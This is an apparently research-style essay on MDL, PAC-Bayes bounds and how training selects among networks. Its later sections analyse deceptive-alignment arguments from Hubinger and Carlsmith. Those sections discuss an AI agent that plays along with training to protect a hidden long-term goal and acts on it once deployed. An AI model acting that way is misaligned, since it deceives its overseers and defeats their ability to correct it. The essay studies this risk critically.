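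A deployed network may suffer both losses, because it is one hypothesis with frozen weights. Poland and Hutter's bounds for static MDL do not apply to it, even if training found the exact MAP estimate. How serious the losses are depends on the network. The rules in the example ignore past observations, whereas a language model receives the preceding text as input and can change its predictions in response.

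A MAP estimate frozen after enough data will predict well from then on. Hutter (2009) proves this in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*. He compares the probabilities that the MAP estimate and the true distribution give to every event in the whole future, and shows that the largest difference between them goes to zero as the data grow. The proof works for any countable list that contains the true distribution, and it does not assume that the observations are independent.

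An observer can't tell from the theorem when that point has come. In the example, it comes after 1,023 symbols, when the last competing rule is eliminated, but the observer has seen only 1s both before and after it. With a million rules, it would come after nearly a million symbols.

A MAP estimate can predict well and still be false. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the machine always prints 0, and the rule "always 0" has a prior weight of 1/8. The only rival has the other 7/8 and assigns the symbol 1 a probability of 1/2 at step 1, 1/4 at step 2, 1/8 at step 3 and so on. Under the rival, the chance of never seeing a 1 is about 29 percent, so its prior weight times the probability it gives to the data never falls below 0.25. For the true rule, this product is always 0.125. The MAP estimate is therefore always the false rival, although by step 20 the rival gives the wrong symbol a probability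 of less than one in a million.

### When MDL does nearly as well as the mixture

A large total error is less worrying when it is spread thinly over a very long time. Poland and Hutter give an example with coins that all have the same prior weight. The true coin is fair, and the others show 1 with probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, with the distance from 1/2 halving each time. With 2^20 coins, about a million, static MDL's total squared error in the probability of a 1 is at least 12,483, while the mixture's is at most 6.9.

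However, the expected squared error after n flips is at most K/n, where K is the description length of the true coin, here 20 bits. After 10,000 flips it is at most 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 4 or 5 percentage points in the probability. Even if the squared error always equalled K/n, the predictor would need more than 10^270 flips to accumulate the total of 12,483. Poland and Hutter call this behaviour tolerable in practice. They call the example with 1,024 rules critical, because the error there stays large for about 1/w steps.

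A coin that is hard to tell from a fair one makes almost the same forecasts, so using it by mistake adds little error. In the example with the switching rules, however, a rival rule makes the same predictions as the true one until it switches, and completely different predictions afterward, so nothing observed before the switch distinguishes the two.

For coins, Poland and Hutter also show that even MDL's total error is at most proportional to K if hypotheses very close to the truth are sufficiently complex, so that the true hypothesis does not have many simple near-copies. This condition holds, for instance, if the possible probabilities are finite binary fractions, such as 0.1011, and each has a description at least as long as its number of digits. In their simulations of this case, the total error was no more than about half of K. A short list of hypotheses also keeps the total error small,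 because the error is then at most of the order of the number of hypotheses plus K.

For independent and identically distributed data, Poland and Hutter cite more general proofs that MDL's error at each step shrinks quickly if the total prior weight of complex hypotheses is small enough, or if the observer penalizes complexity slightly more than usual. They note that, because of the switching rules, no similar result can hold for all data without a further assumption.

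We only partly know how well MDL predicts with Solomonoff's own prior. In the list of 1,024 rules, the true rule has no more weight than its rivals. With a program prior, "always 1" has a very short program, while a rule that switches at step 700 needs extra bits to specify the 700. For this reason, rules that match the true rule at first and then depart from it will often have longer programs. Poland and Hutter report a bound for deterministic sequences that is consistent with this, since it grows only with the cube of the program length, though it also contains a constant that may be huge.

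For coins weighted by Kolmogorov complexity, there is only a conjecture that would give a small bound in some cases. MDL does badly on a universal machine constructed to assign N-bit programs to the fair coin and to a whole series of nearly fair ones. The total error is then of order 2^N. No one knows whether this can happen on a machine that wasn't designed for the purpose, partly because there is no good definition of a natural machine.

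### Bounds for one frozen hypothesis

When data are independent and identically distributed, a much better guarantee holds for a single hypothesis, even if it never changes again. We fix a prior over a list of hypotheses, draw n examples at random and measure how often each hypothesis is wrong on them. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on the examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

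To cover the whole list, allow each hypothesis h a chance of failure equal to its prior weight w(h) times a small number δ. These chances add up to at most δ. Solving for ε shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

true error ≤ error on the examples + √( (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Researchers often call this the Occam bound, because simple hypotheses get a smaller penalty. Like Solomonoff's theorem, it depends on the logarithm of the weight. For a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit description and 100,000 examples, the penalty is about 5.9 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. The limit for static MDL with a 1,000-bit source was a number with more than 300 digits. Even if every hypothesis on the list is poor, the Occam bound still limits how much worse the chosen one is on new examples than on the old ones, because it doesn't assume realizability.

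PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to an observer who draws a hypothesis from some distribution Q and predicts with it. They cap the average true error of such draws at the average error on the examples plus a penalty that grows with the relative entropy between Q and the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis from a countable list, the relative entropy is ln(1/w), and the bound reduces to an Occam bound, apart from small terms.

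*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that the penalty depends only on the chosen hypothesis's prior weight and its performance on the data, regardless of how that hypothesis was chosen. The bound therefore covers a MAP estimate, a posterior sample and whatever gradient descent finds.

Large networks can have very large penalties. A network with a billion weights stored in 4 bits each has a 4-billion-bit description. With a billion independent examples, the penalty, which is the square root in the Occam bound, is about 1.18. An error-rate limit above 100 percent is vacuous, meaning it would hold for any predictor. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous results of many older bounds to the immense number of parameters. If someone can compress the same network to a tenth of its size without making it much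 worse, the penalty falls to about 0.37.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces how researchers obtained useful bounds in this way. Dziugaite and Roy got one in 2017 by searching for the distribution over network weights that made the PAC-Bayes bound smallest. Like many later results, their bound applies to a stochastic network, which draws its weights at random for each use, rather than to the single network that people deploy. Compressing networks gave further bounds, including an error limit of 40.9 percent for the image classifier MobileViT on ImageNet photographs. By 2024 researchers had non-vacuous bounds for large language models such as LLaMA 2, but these also relied on compressing or otherwise modifying the model.

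More recent results are stronger. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a way to compress language models using training data that the models generate themselves. Among models trained once through 2 billion tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), larger models had both better bounds and better actual test loss. Bounds based on storing each weight with fewer bits were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. If the trend continues, the bound on the gap between training and test performance would shrink towards zero in very large models.

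The work on verifiable rewards applies a Solomonoff prior to reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the reward, for example by comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer. It measures the description length of the change that this training makes to an already trained model. Describing that change can take far less information than describing the whole model.

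These results show that a single network, without any averaging, can have a meaningful guarantee. The guarantee covers performance on new examples from the same source as the old ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other systems' outputs, makes this explicit by defining the examples as independent draws from one distribution and the true error as the average loss on that same distribution.

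The switching rules show how much this matters. Suppose an observer wants to predict the machine's first 1,024 symbols and sees 512 of them, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Any rule that fits the sample must switch after the latest step in it, which is almost always close to 1,024. On average, even the worst rule that fits is wrong on fewer than two of the 1,024 steps, so freezing it does almost no harm. If the observer instead sees steps 1 to 512, a rule that fits may be wrong on every step from 513 onwards. The list, the prior and the number of examples are the same in both cases, but in the second the later steps do not come from the same source as the examples.

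A guarantee can extend to a modest change in the inputs. If no input becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in training, the error rate can rise at most tenfold, so a limit of 2 percent becomes a limit of 20 percent. But if an input never occurred in training, no such multiplier exists, and the network may be wrong on it every time without violating the guarantee. Static MDL's guarantee covers arbitrary changes in the inputs, but it has the exponentially larger limit and requires selecting a hypothesis again after each observation.

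The CoinRun agent is an example of this gap. A PAC-Bayes bound on its performance could be correct and tight for levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The bound would hold whether the agent's goal was to get the coin or to go right, and it would give no limit on how often the agent misses a coin placed elsewhere.

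## What kind of single hypothesis training selects

Whether the CoinRun agent learns to get the coin or to go right depends on how training selects among the networks that fit the data. Training might return the MAP estimate, or it might behave like a random draw from the posterior. The result might also depend on the path of training, including the starting weights, the order of the examples and the step size, in a way neither description captures.

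These accounts predict different results when someone repeats the training with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well and have posterior probabilities of 51 and 49 percent. If training returns the MAP estimate, every run ends with the more probable function. If training draws from the posterior, about 51 percent of runs do. If the outcome depends on the path training takes, the split could be 90 to 10 in favor of either function, and changing the learning rate or the order of the data could shift it.

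If training runs with different seeds learn different functions, that rules out only an exact search for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis. The runs could still be sampling from a posterior, because repeated draws also differ. To tell sampling from path dependence, researchers need to estimate the posterior and compare it with how often training produces each function.

### Weight settings and functions

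"The most probable network" can mean the most probable setting of the weights or the most probable function, and these can differ. Suppose one setting has a posterior probability of 1 percent and computes function A, while 990,000 other settings have a probability of 0.0001 percent each and all compute function B. A search for the most probable setting always returns A, even though B has a total probability of 99 percent and a random draw from the posterior would return it 99 times in 100.

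Many long programs can together outweigh a short one in Solomonoff's mixture. The effect is much larger in a neural network, because most tiny changes to the weights leave the function unchanged if the function is defined as a list of labels. Weights vary almost continuously, so any exact setting has practically zero probability. A function's probability is the total volume of the settings that compute it, weighted by the prior.

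The most probable setting also depends on how one writes the weights. Describing the same network by the logarithms of its weights can move the peak of the probability density to a different setting, but it doesn't change the volume belonging to each function.

### Training as a search for the MAP estimate

If training with a penalty on large weights always found the MAP estimate, the network would behave the same whatever the seed. But gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts, so different seeds can lead to different local minima. On this account, any variation between runs arises because the search failed to find the MAP estimate.

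Some alignment researchers compare training a network to searching for a MAP estimate, because they think an efficient algorithm will probably run one hypothesis most of the time instead of all of them. If the comparison is right, training from several random starting points might recover something like the few most probable hypotheses. A counterargument is that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that the differences shrink as networks grow. Repeated runs would then find much the same hypothesis, and might never find another with slightly less posterior weight.

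Agreement between runs would not confirm the MAP account, though. If one function has 99.9 percent of the posterior probability, random draws from the posterior will also return it nearly always.

### Comparing training with the posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the sampling account directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). They estimated how often training arrives at a given function and compared this with the function's posterior probability.

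Their main experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and learned from 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They then recorded its labels for 100 further images and treated this list of labels as the network's function. Two networks with the same list counted as the same function, even if their weights differed. There are 2^100 possible lists, or about 10^30, and a network this large can produce any of them while labelling all the training images correctly.

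To estimate how often training finds each function, Mingard and colleagues trained a network from random starting weights until it first labelled every training image correctly, then recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. They repeated this a million times and counted how often each list of labels appeared.

The posterior probability has a simple form here, because a function either fits the training set S or does not:

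P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the chance that random weights compute the function f, and P(S) is the chance that they compute some function that fits S. As in the example of the machine that printed 1, 1, 1, the probability of functions that fail on the data drops to zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. All differences in probability among the remaining functions come from the untrained network's prior.

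Almost no random network labels 10,000 images correctly, so it is impractical to estimate this by drawing random weights and keeping the networks that fit. Mingard and colleagues instead approximated the random networks with a Gaussian process, which their outputs approach as the layers become wider. In a Gaussian process, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, so standard formulas give the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known. The researchers drew from this distribution a million times, turned each output into a label, and counted the lists as before.

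The two counts agreed closely. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under each method. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is small given that the average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10^−30. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88 percent of the test images on average, and the Bayesian draws 1.61 percent.

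These results count against a strict MAP account at the level of functions. If training always returned the most probable function, a million runs would have produced one list of labels instead of hundreds. But the two accounts' predictions become more similar with more data. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, fewer functions made up 90 percent of the probability, and training matched the posterior more closely.

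Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other networks and tasks. They trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on pictures of clothing, and a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, on 45,000 film reviews. They also used 301 radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. Several variants of gradient descent gave broadly similar results. For cross-entropy, a common loss function in classification, they could not sample from the posterior exactly, so they used an approximation. The agreement was weaker there, possibly because of the approximation.

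### Why training might find large regions

Gradient descent does not draw weights at random and test whether they fit, so the agreement needs an explanation. Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic one. Every function has a region of weight settings that compute it and a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training arrives at that function. The two need not be the same size, but if one function's region is a trillion times larger than another's, its basin will probably be much larger too, even if training distorts the ratio by a factor of ten or a hundred.

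The researchers also compare this with evolution. In models of how RNA molecules evolve, the shapes that evolution reaches first are roughly those that random genetic sequences produce most often. A search can favour common outcomes because it finds them sooner. The comparison suits the experiments because training stopped as soon as the network made no mistakes on the training set.

A more formal argument, from physics, is that gradient descent with a small amount of uniform random noise eventually settles into a distribution with the form of a Bayesian posterior. But the noise in stochastic gradient descent is larger in some directions than in others, so the result is not exact, and reaching that distribution might take far too long in practice.

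If the heuristic explanation is right, other influences on training should matter more, and the match should weaken, when the posterior favours some functions less strongly. Mingard and colleagues tested this by replacing 20 percent of the training labels with random ones. The optimiser still found functions that together held 99.3 percent of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 percent of the training runs ended in them. The other runs ended in functions that never appeared among the Bayesian draws. The trained networks also made more than twice as many errors on the test images, 13.4 percent against 5.8 percent.

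The sampling account therefore works best where the prior strongly favours a few functions. Earlier work that Mingard and colleagues cite suggests that this prior favours simple functions. For many ways of turning random inputs into outputs, a theorem related to Solomonoff's theory sets an upper limit on each output's probability, and this limit falls exponentially as the output's description length grows. For networks, the random input is the weights and the output is the function. Because the theorem sets only an upper limit, it also permits an almost uniform prior. Some very deep networks with large random weights come close to that case, and their prior favours simple functions only slightly.

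The researchers could not compute Kolmogorov complexity in the MNIST experiment, so they measured how many test images would get a different label after a small change to the image. Functions that were simpler by this measure tended to have higher posterior probabilities and fewer errors.

### What the training procedure changes

Mingard and colleagues say that the posterior determines the outcome of training "to first order", but they also document differences. A posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so if it alone determined the outcome, the number of images in each training batch would not matter. With cross-entropy loss, however, the average test error was 1.13 percent for batches of 32 images and 2.67 percent for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14 percent. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave better results.

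The distribution over functions also depended on the optimiser. Adam and Adagrad, two variants of gradient descent, gave similar distributions. RMSprop and Adadelta gave distributions that resembled each other but differed noticeably from those of Adam and Adagrad. A theoretical version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of the probability under ordinary training.

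Whether such differences are small depends on the question. Mingard and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why large networks generalize at all, and for that purpose a factor of ten is minor on a scale that runs over 30 orders of magnitude. But if two candidate functions have similar posterior weights, as in the 51-to-49 example, a factor of ten in favour of one determines which function most runs produce.

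The experiments were also limited to networks with wide layers, for which the Gaussian process is a good approximation. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and others (2020) found larger differences when they estimated the posterior of finite-width networks by another method. Each function was also just a list of at most 100 labels for examples like those in training, so networks with identical lists can still label other kinds of images differently.

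### One hundred networks with the same test score

Experiments on language models show how large those differences can be. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. They fine-tuned 100 copies of it, which means they trained each one further, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

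On new sentence pairs from the same source as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. Any two networks gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. Of the 9,815 test pairs, there were 6,526 that all 100 networks answered correctly and 526 that all 100 answered incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. This often works on the training data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a network that scored near zero was consistently following the wrong rule.

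The runs gave reasonably consistent results in five of the six main categories of the second test. Almost every network failed on passive sentences, for example, with accuracies between 0 and 4 percent. The training data and the shared starting weights seem to have determined how the networks generalized in some categories but not in others.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima and that training does not favor any of them, so the starting weights and the order of the examples can easily determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that supports part of this explanation. They found that the networks that had learned to use syntax and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss. Once a run had settled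 in one basin, small downhill steps would not carry it into the other.

The same thing had happened in simpler settings. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber and others that trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All scored above 99 percent on familiar data, but their accuracy on one set of unfamiliar sequences ranged from almost 0 to over 90 percent. In another experiment, by Liška and others, 5,000 networks learned tasks that required them to combine simple operations. Most failed on new combinations, but a few succeeded. A researcher who had trained only a handful might have concluded that this kind of network could not learn the general rule.

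### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from failures in which a network does best on the training data by following the wrong rule. For example, in one medical dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. A network has to use the ink to predict the diagnosis as well as possible on such data, so every good run will produce a network with this defect. With underspecification, a network that follows the right rule does just as well in training as one that doesn't, so training performance doesn't determine which one the pipeline returns.

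D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pre-trained network. They tested all 80 models on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of the same photographs with artificial distortions such as pixelation. The table shows these results and those for BERT. The last column gives categories where the runs varied widely.

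| Networks | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT models | 83.6 to 84.8% | 0 to 66% with subject and object swapped |
| 50 ResNet-50 models | 75.9% on average, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% on pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT models | 86.2% on average, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% on images with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |

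The image classifiers varied far less than the BERT models, but their scores on some altered images were still spread about 20 times as widely as on ordinary ones. On brighter images, the spread was only two or three times as large. A network's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its rank on the altered ones, so developers could not have used test scores to pick the more robust networks.

Accuracy scores can also fail to show how often networks disagree. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, two ResNet-50 models gave different answers 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects. Some of this increase is expected, because networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to make different ones. But the accuracies of the 50 models on the unusual photographs also varied more than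 they would have if each model's mistakes had been random.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in systems designed for medical use. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Copies that behaved almost identically on the camera types in the training data differed on a new type. For instance, the predicted probabilities of two copies matched the actual frequencies of disease equally well on familiar cameras, but this calibration differed markedly between them on the new camera. They also found signs that the accuracy of a network that classifies skin conditions varied with the seed on some skin types, although they describe that evidence as exploratory.

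### How much of the spread is real

Two networks that are equally accurate across all possible examples can get different scores on a test set of a few hundred, because they make mistakes on different examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality. In one experiment, it compares two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing.

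For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole source of examples was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent difference between seeds was therefore due to chance, and the best 15 percent of runs on one test set did only 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the trained networks.

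Luck of this kind cannot explain a range from 0 to 66 percent in the BERT experiment. The larger of the two networks also varied much more between runs, even on data like the training data, contrary to the argument that larger networks vary less. Among the image classifiers, two copies of BiT disagreed less often than two copies of ResNet-50 on the unusual photographs, but BiT's accuracy varied more from copy to copy. These results cover only a few models and tasks, and the larger models also differed in how they were trained, so the results do not establish a trend or support the assumption that scale alone makes runs alike.

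### Sampling or path dependence

The BERT results are consistent with both path dependence and sampling. If networks that rely on the shortcut have most of the posterior probability and networks that use syntax have the rest, random draws from it would also produce mostly poor scores and a few better ones. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each kind of network appeared but did not estimate the posterior probability of either.

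The results are also consistent with the experiments on MNIST. When a function is defined as a list of labels for ordinary images, the posterior can be concentrated on a few tens of functions, even if the same networks vary widely in what they do with unusual images. So training can come close to sampling from the posterior while a network's behaviour in new situations still depends on chance.

If changing the training procedure systematically shifts the results, that is evidence for path dependence in the stronger sense. Batch size had such an effect in the MNIST experiments. For the agents described earlier that learned two goals one after the other, the order of the goals affected what they later did. A posterior computed from all the data together would be the same for both orders.

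Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment treats low path dependence as meaning that separate training runs produce similar networks. This leaves out a possibility shown by the sampling account, that outcomes can vary widely between seeds while their frequencies depend only on the architecture and the data. In that case, an argument about which networks are most probable could still give the right odds, even if it could not predict which network a particular run will produce.

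### Models with several stages of training

The experiments with BERT, ResNet-50 and MNIST leave most of these questions open for the largest current language models. Developers usually pre-train such a model on a huge amount of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

McCoy and colleagues repeated only fine-tuning. They conjecture that their networks might have varied even more if they had also repeated BERT's pre-training with new seeds. Repeating every stage for a frontier model would mean paying for the whole training run each time. Repeating only the last stage costs less, but it cannot reveal variation from earlier stages. If a tendency comes from pre-training, every copy may share it, even though a second pre-training run could have turned out differently.

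Comparing training with the posterior is harder still. Mingard and colleagues needed between 10,000 and a million runs of small networks to see individual functions recur. They note that doubling the number of test examples roughly squares the number of runs required, so an experiment that needs 10,000 runs for 50 examples would need about 100 million runs for 100 examples. Two runs of a model that writes long answers would almost never agree word for word, so researchers would have to group behaviours into types, such as using the shortcut or using syntax, and estimate the posterior probability of each type.

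Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because the posterior in the MNIST experiments assumes a fixed set of labelled examples. Here, the model's actions determine which situations it encounters and which rewards it receives. A run that finds a successful strategy early will see more of the situations that strategy leads to, and later training will build on that strategy. Another run from the same starting weights may collect quite different data. It is then unclear which data the posterior should be conditioned on, and small differences early in training have more ways to grow than with fixed data.

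To measure the effect of this stage, researchers would need to run reinforcement learning several times from the same pre-trained model, then test the resulting models in situations where the candidate rules or goals lead to different behaviour. Scores on ordinary tasks would not be enough, since the 100 BERT models differed by little more than one percentage point on them.

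## Reasoning about the most probable goal-program

Because repeated training runs are so expensive for large models, some alignment researchers have tried to work out the likely goal in advance, from what they know about how training selects among networks. Their argument runs like this:

1. Several goal-programs fit everything the system did in training.
2. A prior that favours simplicity ranks them, with the shortest at the top.
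3. Training returns the top-ranked goal-program.
4. The system therefore probably has the simplest goal that fits.

The CoinRun agent illustrates the first premise, since "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training. The ranking and the claim that training follows it need more defence. A toy model from 2021 shows the reasoning behind the ranking.

### Two agents with the same search procedure

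The model compares two agents. Each looks at the possible actions, estimates how much utility would follow from each one, and takes the best. They differ only in the utility function U, which scores the future states s:

M_aligned(x) = the action a that maximizes E[ Σ U_aligned(s) | a ]

M_deceptive(x) = the action a that maximizes E[ Σ U_deceptive(s) | a ]

Here x is the agent's input and E is the expected value. Because both programs contain the same search procedure, its length cancels when we subtract one from the other:

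K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive)

Suppose, for illustration, that the search procedure takes 10,000 bits, the aligned utility function takes 500 bits, and the other utility function takes 30. The two programs differ in length by less than 5 percent, but a prior that halves with every extra bit makes the shorter one 2^470 (about 3 × 10^141) times as probable.

The aligned utility function is long because it must include everything that training rewards. An agent that cared about only part of it would lose reward. The deceptive agent's utility function can be almost anything, as long as it concerns the long run and the agent understands that training will change it if it performs badly. Such an agent earns reward as a means to its own end, like the agent on the grid that went to corner A until its weights were frozen. A more complicated training objective therefore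 lengthens the aligned program but not the deceptive one.

The two agents must also be able to tell training from later use. If nothing distinguished deployment from training, the deceptive agent would never have occasion to act on its own goal.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger applies the same reasoning to a model made up of a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. He assumes training so varied that every surviving candidate must understand the world and what the developers want, which makes the first two parts the same for all of them. The objective can then take three forms. The weights may contain the training objective in full. They may instead contain a pointer, an instruction to find out what the developers want and do that. Or the objective may be any simple long-term goal, and the model behaves well because doing so serves that goal. Hubinger compares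 the shortest objective of each kind and concludes that, when the training objective is complicated, the simple long-term goal is the shortest of the three.

Hubinger adds that the deceptive model does worse on speed, because it has to work out each time that it should play along. So even within this analysis, the ranking depends on how heavily training penalizes computation compared with description length, and Hubinger says that other factors also affect what training favours.

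### What a goal costs once the system knows the world

Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in his report *Scheming AIs* and questioned how many parameters a simple goal would save. A system that deceives its trainers has to represent what they want anyway, so an aligned goal needs only the extra parameters that connect that concept to whatever chooses the actions. Carlsmith supposes that a world model contains 2^50 concepts. A 50-bit address can pick out any one of them, so at one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the one with the shortest address. That is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

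Defenders of the argument can answer that the world model might be very compact, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, with the system working out everything else each time it runs. The weights would then contain no ready-made concept of what the developers want, so there would be nothing for a goal to point to. Current systems don't look much like this. Carlsmith notes that language models such as GPT-4 seem to represent a very large number of human concepts, including honesty and helpfulness.

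Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on the prior. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity, but under Solomonoff's prior it makes one hypothesis 2^50 (about a million billion) times as probable as another. According to Carlsmith, the most convincing reason to expect a simplicity preference is that a simple algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which raises reward. On that account, 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. The toy model converts bits to probability as Solomonoff induction does, but Carlsmith declines to assume that gradient descent selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

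He also infers that if training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes is irrelevant, the result should be the simplest long-term goal, whether or not it is related to the training tasks. A system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest goal for a system that understands physics. Carlsmith doubts this. In most accounts, deceptive systems pursue something closer to their training, such as gold objects.

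Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for deception. A deceptive agent plays along with training to keep its goal, but playing along does not protect the goal if training keeps simplifying it anyway.

### One short program against sixty-four longer ones

Suppose two goals fit the training data equally well. Goal A has one program of 20 bits, and goal B has 64 programs of 24 bits each. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so each of B's programs has one sixteenth the weight of A's, and together they have four times as much. If nothing else fits, the posterior probability is 20 percent for A and 80 percent for B, or 1.25 percent for each of B's programs. In general, N programs, each d bits longer than a single program, together outweigh it when N is greater than 2^d.

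If training finds the MAP estimate among individual programs, it returns A on every run, so the argument works as stated and knowing the shortest program is enough to predict the result. But as with weight settings and functions, the most probable program may not belong to the most probable goal. A search that treated all 64 of B's programs as one candidate would return B.

If training samples from the posterior, 80 percent of runs end with B, even though A has the shortest program. We can still argue about which goals are probable, but we have to add up the weight of all the programs for each goal, and the result gives only the odds for a run. Hubinger compares only the simplest member of each class because he thinks this approximates the whole class well under a simplicity prior. In this example, the approximation wrongly favors A. For deception, it may understate his own case, since he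 believes a huge number of long-term goals would suffice.

A system that acts on the full mixture gives 80 percent of the weight to the action B recommends and 20 percent to the action A recommends. If feedback then arrives that is nine times as probable under A as under B, the weights change to 69 percent for A and 31 percent for B. The system has no single goal for the argument to identify. The totals for each goal describe what the system will do only until new evidence arrives.

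Under path dependence, the ranking alone does not determine which goal the network learns, because the early steps of training can tip most runs towards either goal. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a separate argument for this case that does not rely on simplicity. Early in training, the network learns rough proxies for what earns reward, such as "go right". It also learns about the world and, eventually, about its own training, so that it knows more about what earns reward than its proxies express. Gradient descent can correct the proxies gradually, with diminishing returns. It can also extend a proxy into a long-term goal, which gives the network a reason to use everything it knows about training to earn reward. Hubinger thinks that extending the proxy takes a smaller change and improves performance sooner. If he is right, the network keeps whatever proxy it had when the extension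 happened, which may be neither the simplest goal nor the most probable one under a prior.

| How the system arises or acts | Result in the example | What predicts the result |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate among programs | A in every run | The most probable program |
| Posterior sample | A in 20% of runs, B in 80% | The total probability of each goal |
| Mixture | 20% of the weight on A's action, 80% on B's, until feedback arrives | The total probability of each goal, updated |
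| Path-dependent training | Unknown | Neither, without facts about the course of training |

The example also shows that a ranking by program length can depend heavily on the choice of programming language. If another language needed five more bits for A and no more for B, all of B's programs would be shorter than A's. Carlsmith notes that discussions of simplicity often ignore the choice of language because it only adds a constant, and he finds it unclear when that is safe. Here a constant of five bits reverses the ranking, though it makes no practical difference to a bound on total error.

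### What a minor hypothesis can do

An observer who doesn't know how a training run turned out can say there is an 80 percent probability that the system has goal B. That figure describes the observer's uncertainty. The trained network has one goal or the other, and doesn't act on B 80 percent of the time and on the other goal 20 percent of the time.

This changes the risk when one hypothesis is dangerous. Suppose a harmful goal has 1 percent of the posterior, all the other goals are harmless, and the system makes 1,000 decisions without feedback. If it draws a fresh hypothesis for each decision, it will make about ten harmful decisions and is almost certain to make at least one. If training instead drew a single posterior sample at the start, there is a 99 percent chance that no decision is harmful and a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

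The average is ten in both cases. The difference between fresh draws and one frozen sample matters most for harm that takes many coordinated steps. If a harmful plan needs 20 particular decisions in a row, the chance that the harmful goal is selected for all 20 is 1 in 10^40 with fresh draws and 1 in 100 with one frozen sample.

This protection holds only if the system's own actions don't change the mixture's weights. If the system counted its past actions as evidence about which hypothesis was correct, one harmful action would rule out every harmless hypothesis, and the system would be certain to take the remaining steps. The chance of completing the plan would again be 1 in 100.

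A system can also add up the weight behind each action and take the action with the most. A harmful goal with 1 percent of the weight would then never determine the action on its own, but in the example with A and B, the system would always do what B recommends. Some stricter proposals let a system act only when its leading hypotheses agree.

A MAP estimate uses only the top-ranked program, however small its share of the posterior. If the number of 24-bit programs for B increased from 64 to 1,584, A's share would fall to 1 percent, but a system that training had selected as the MAP estimate would still pursue A in every run and every decision.

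### Whether one can count goals

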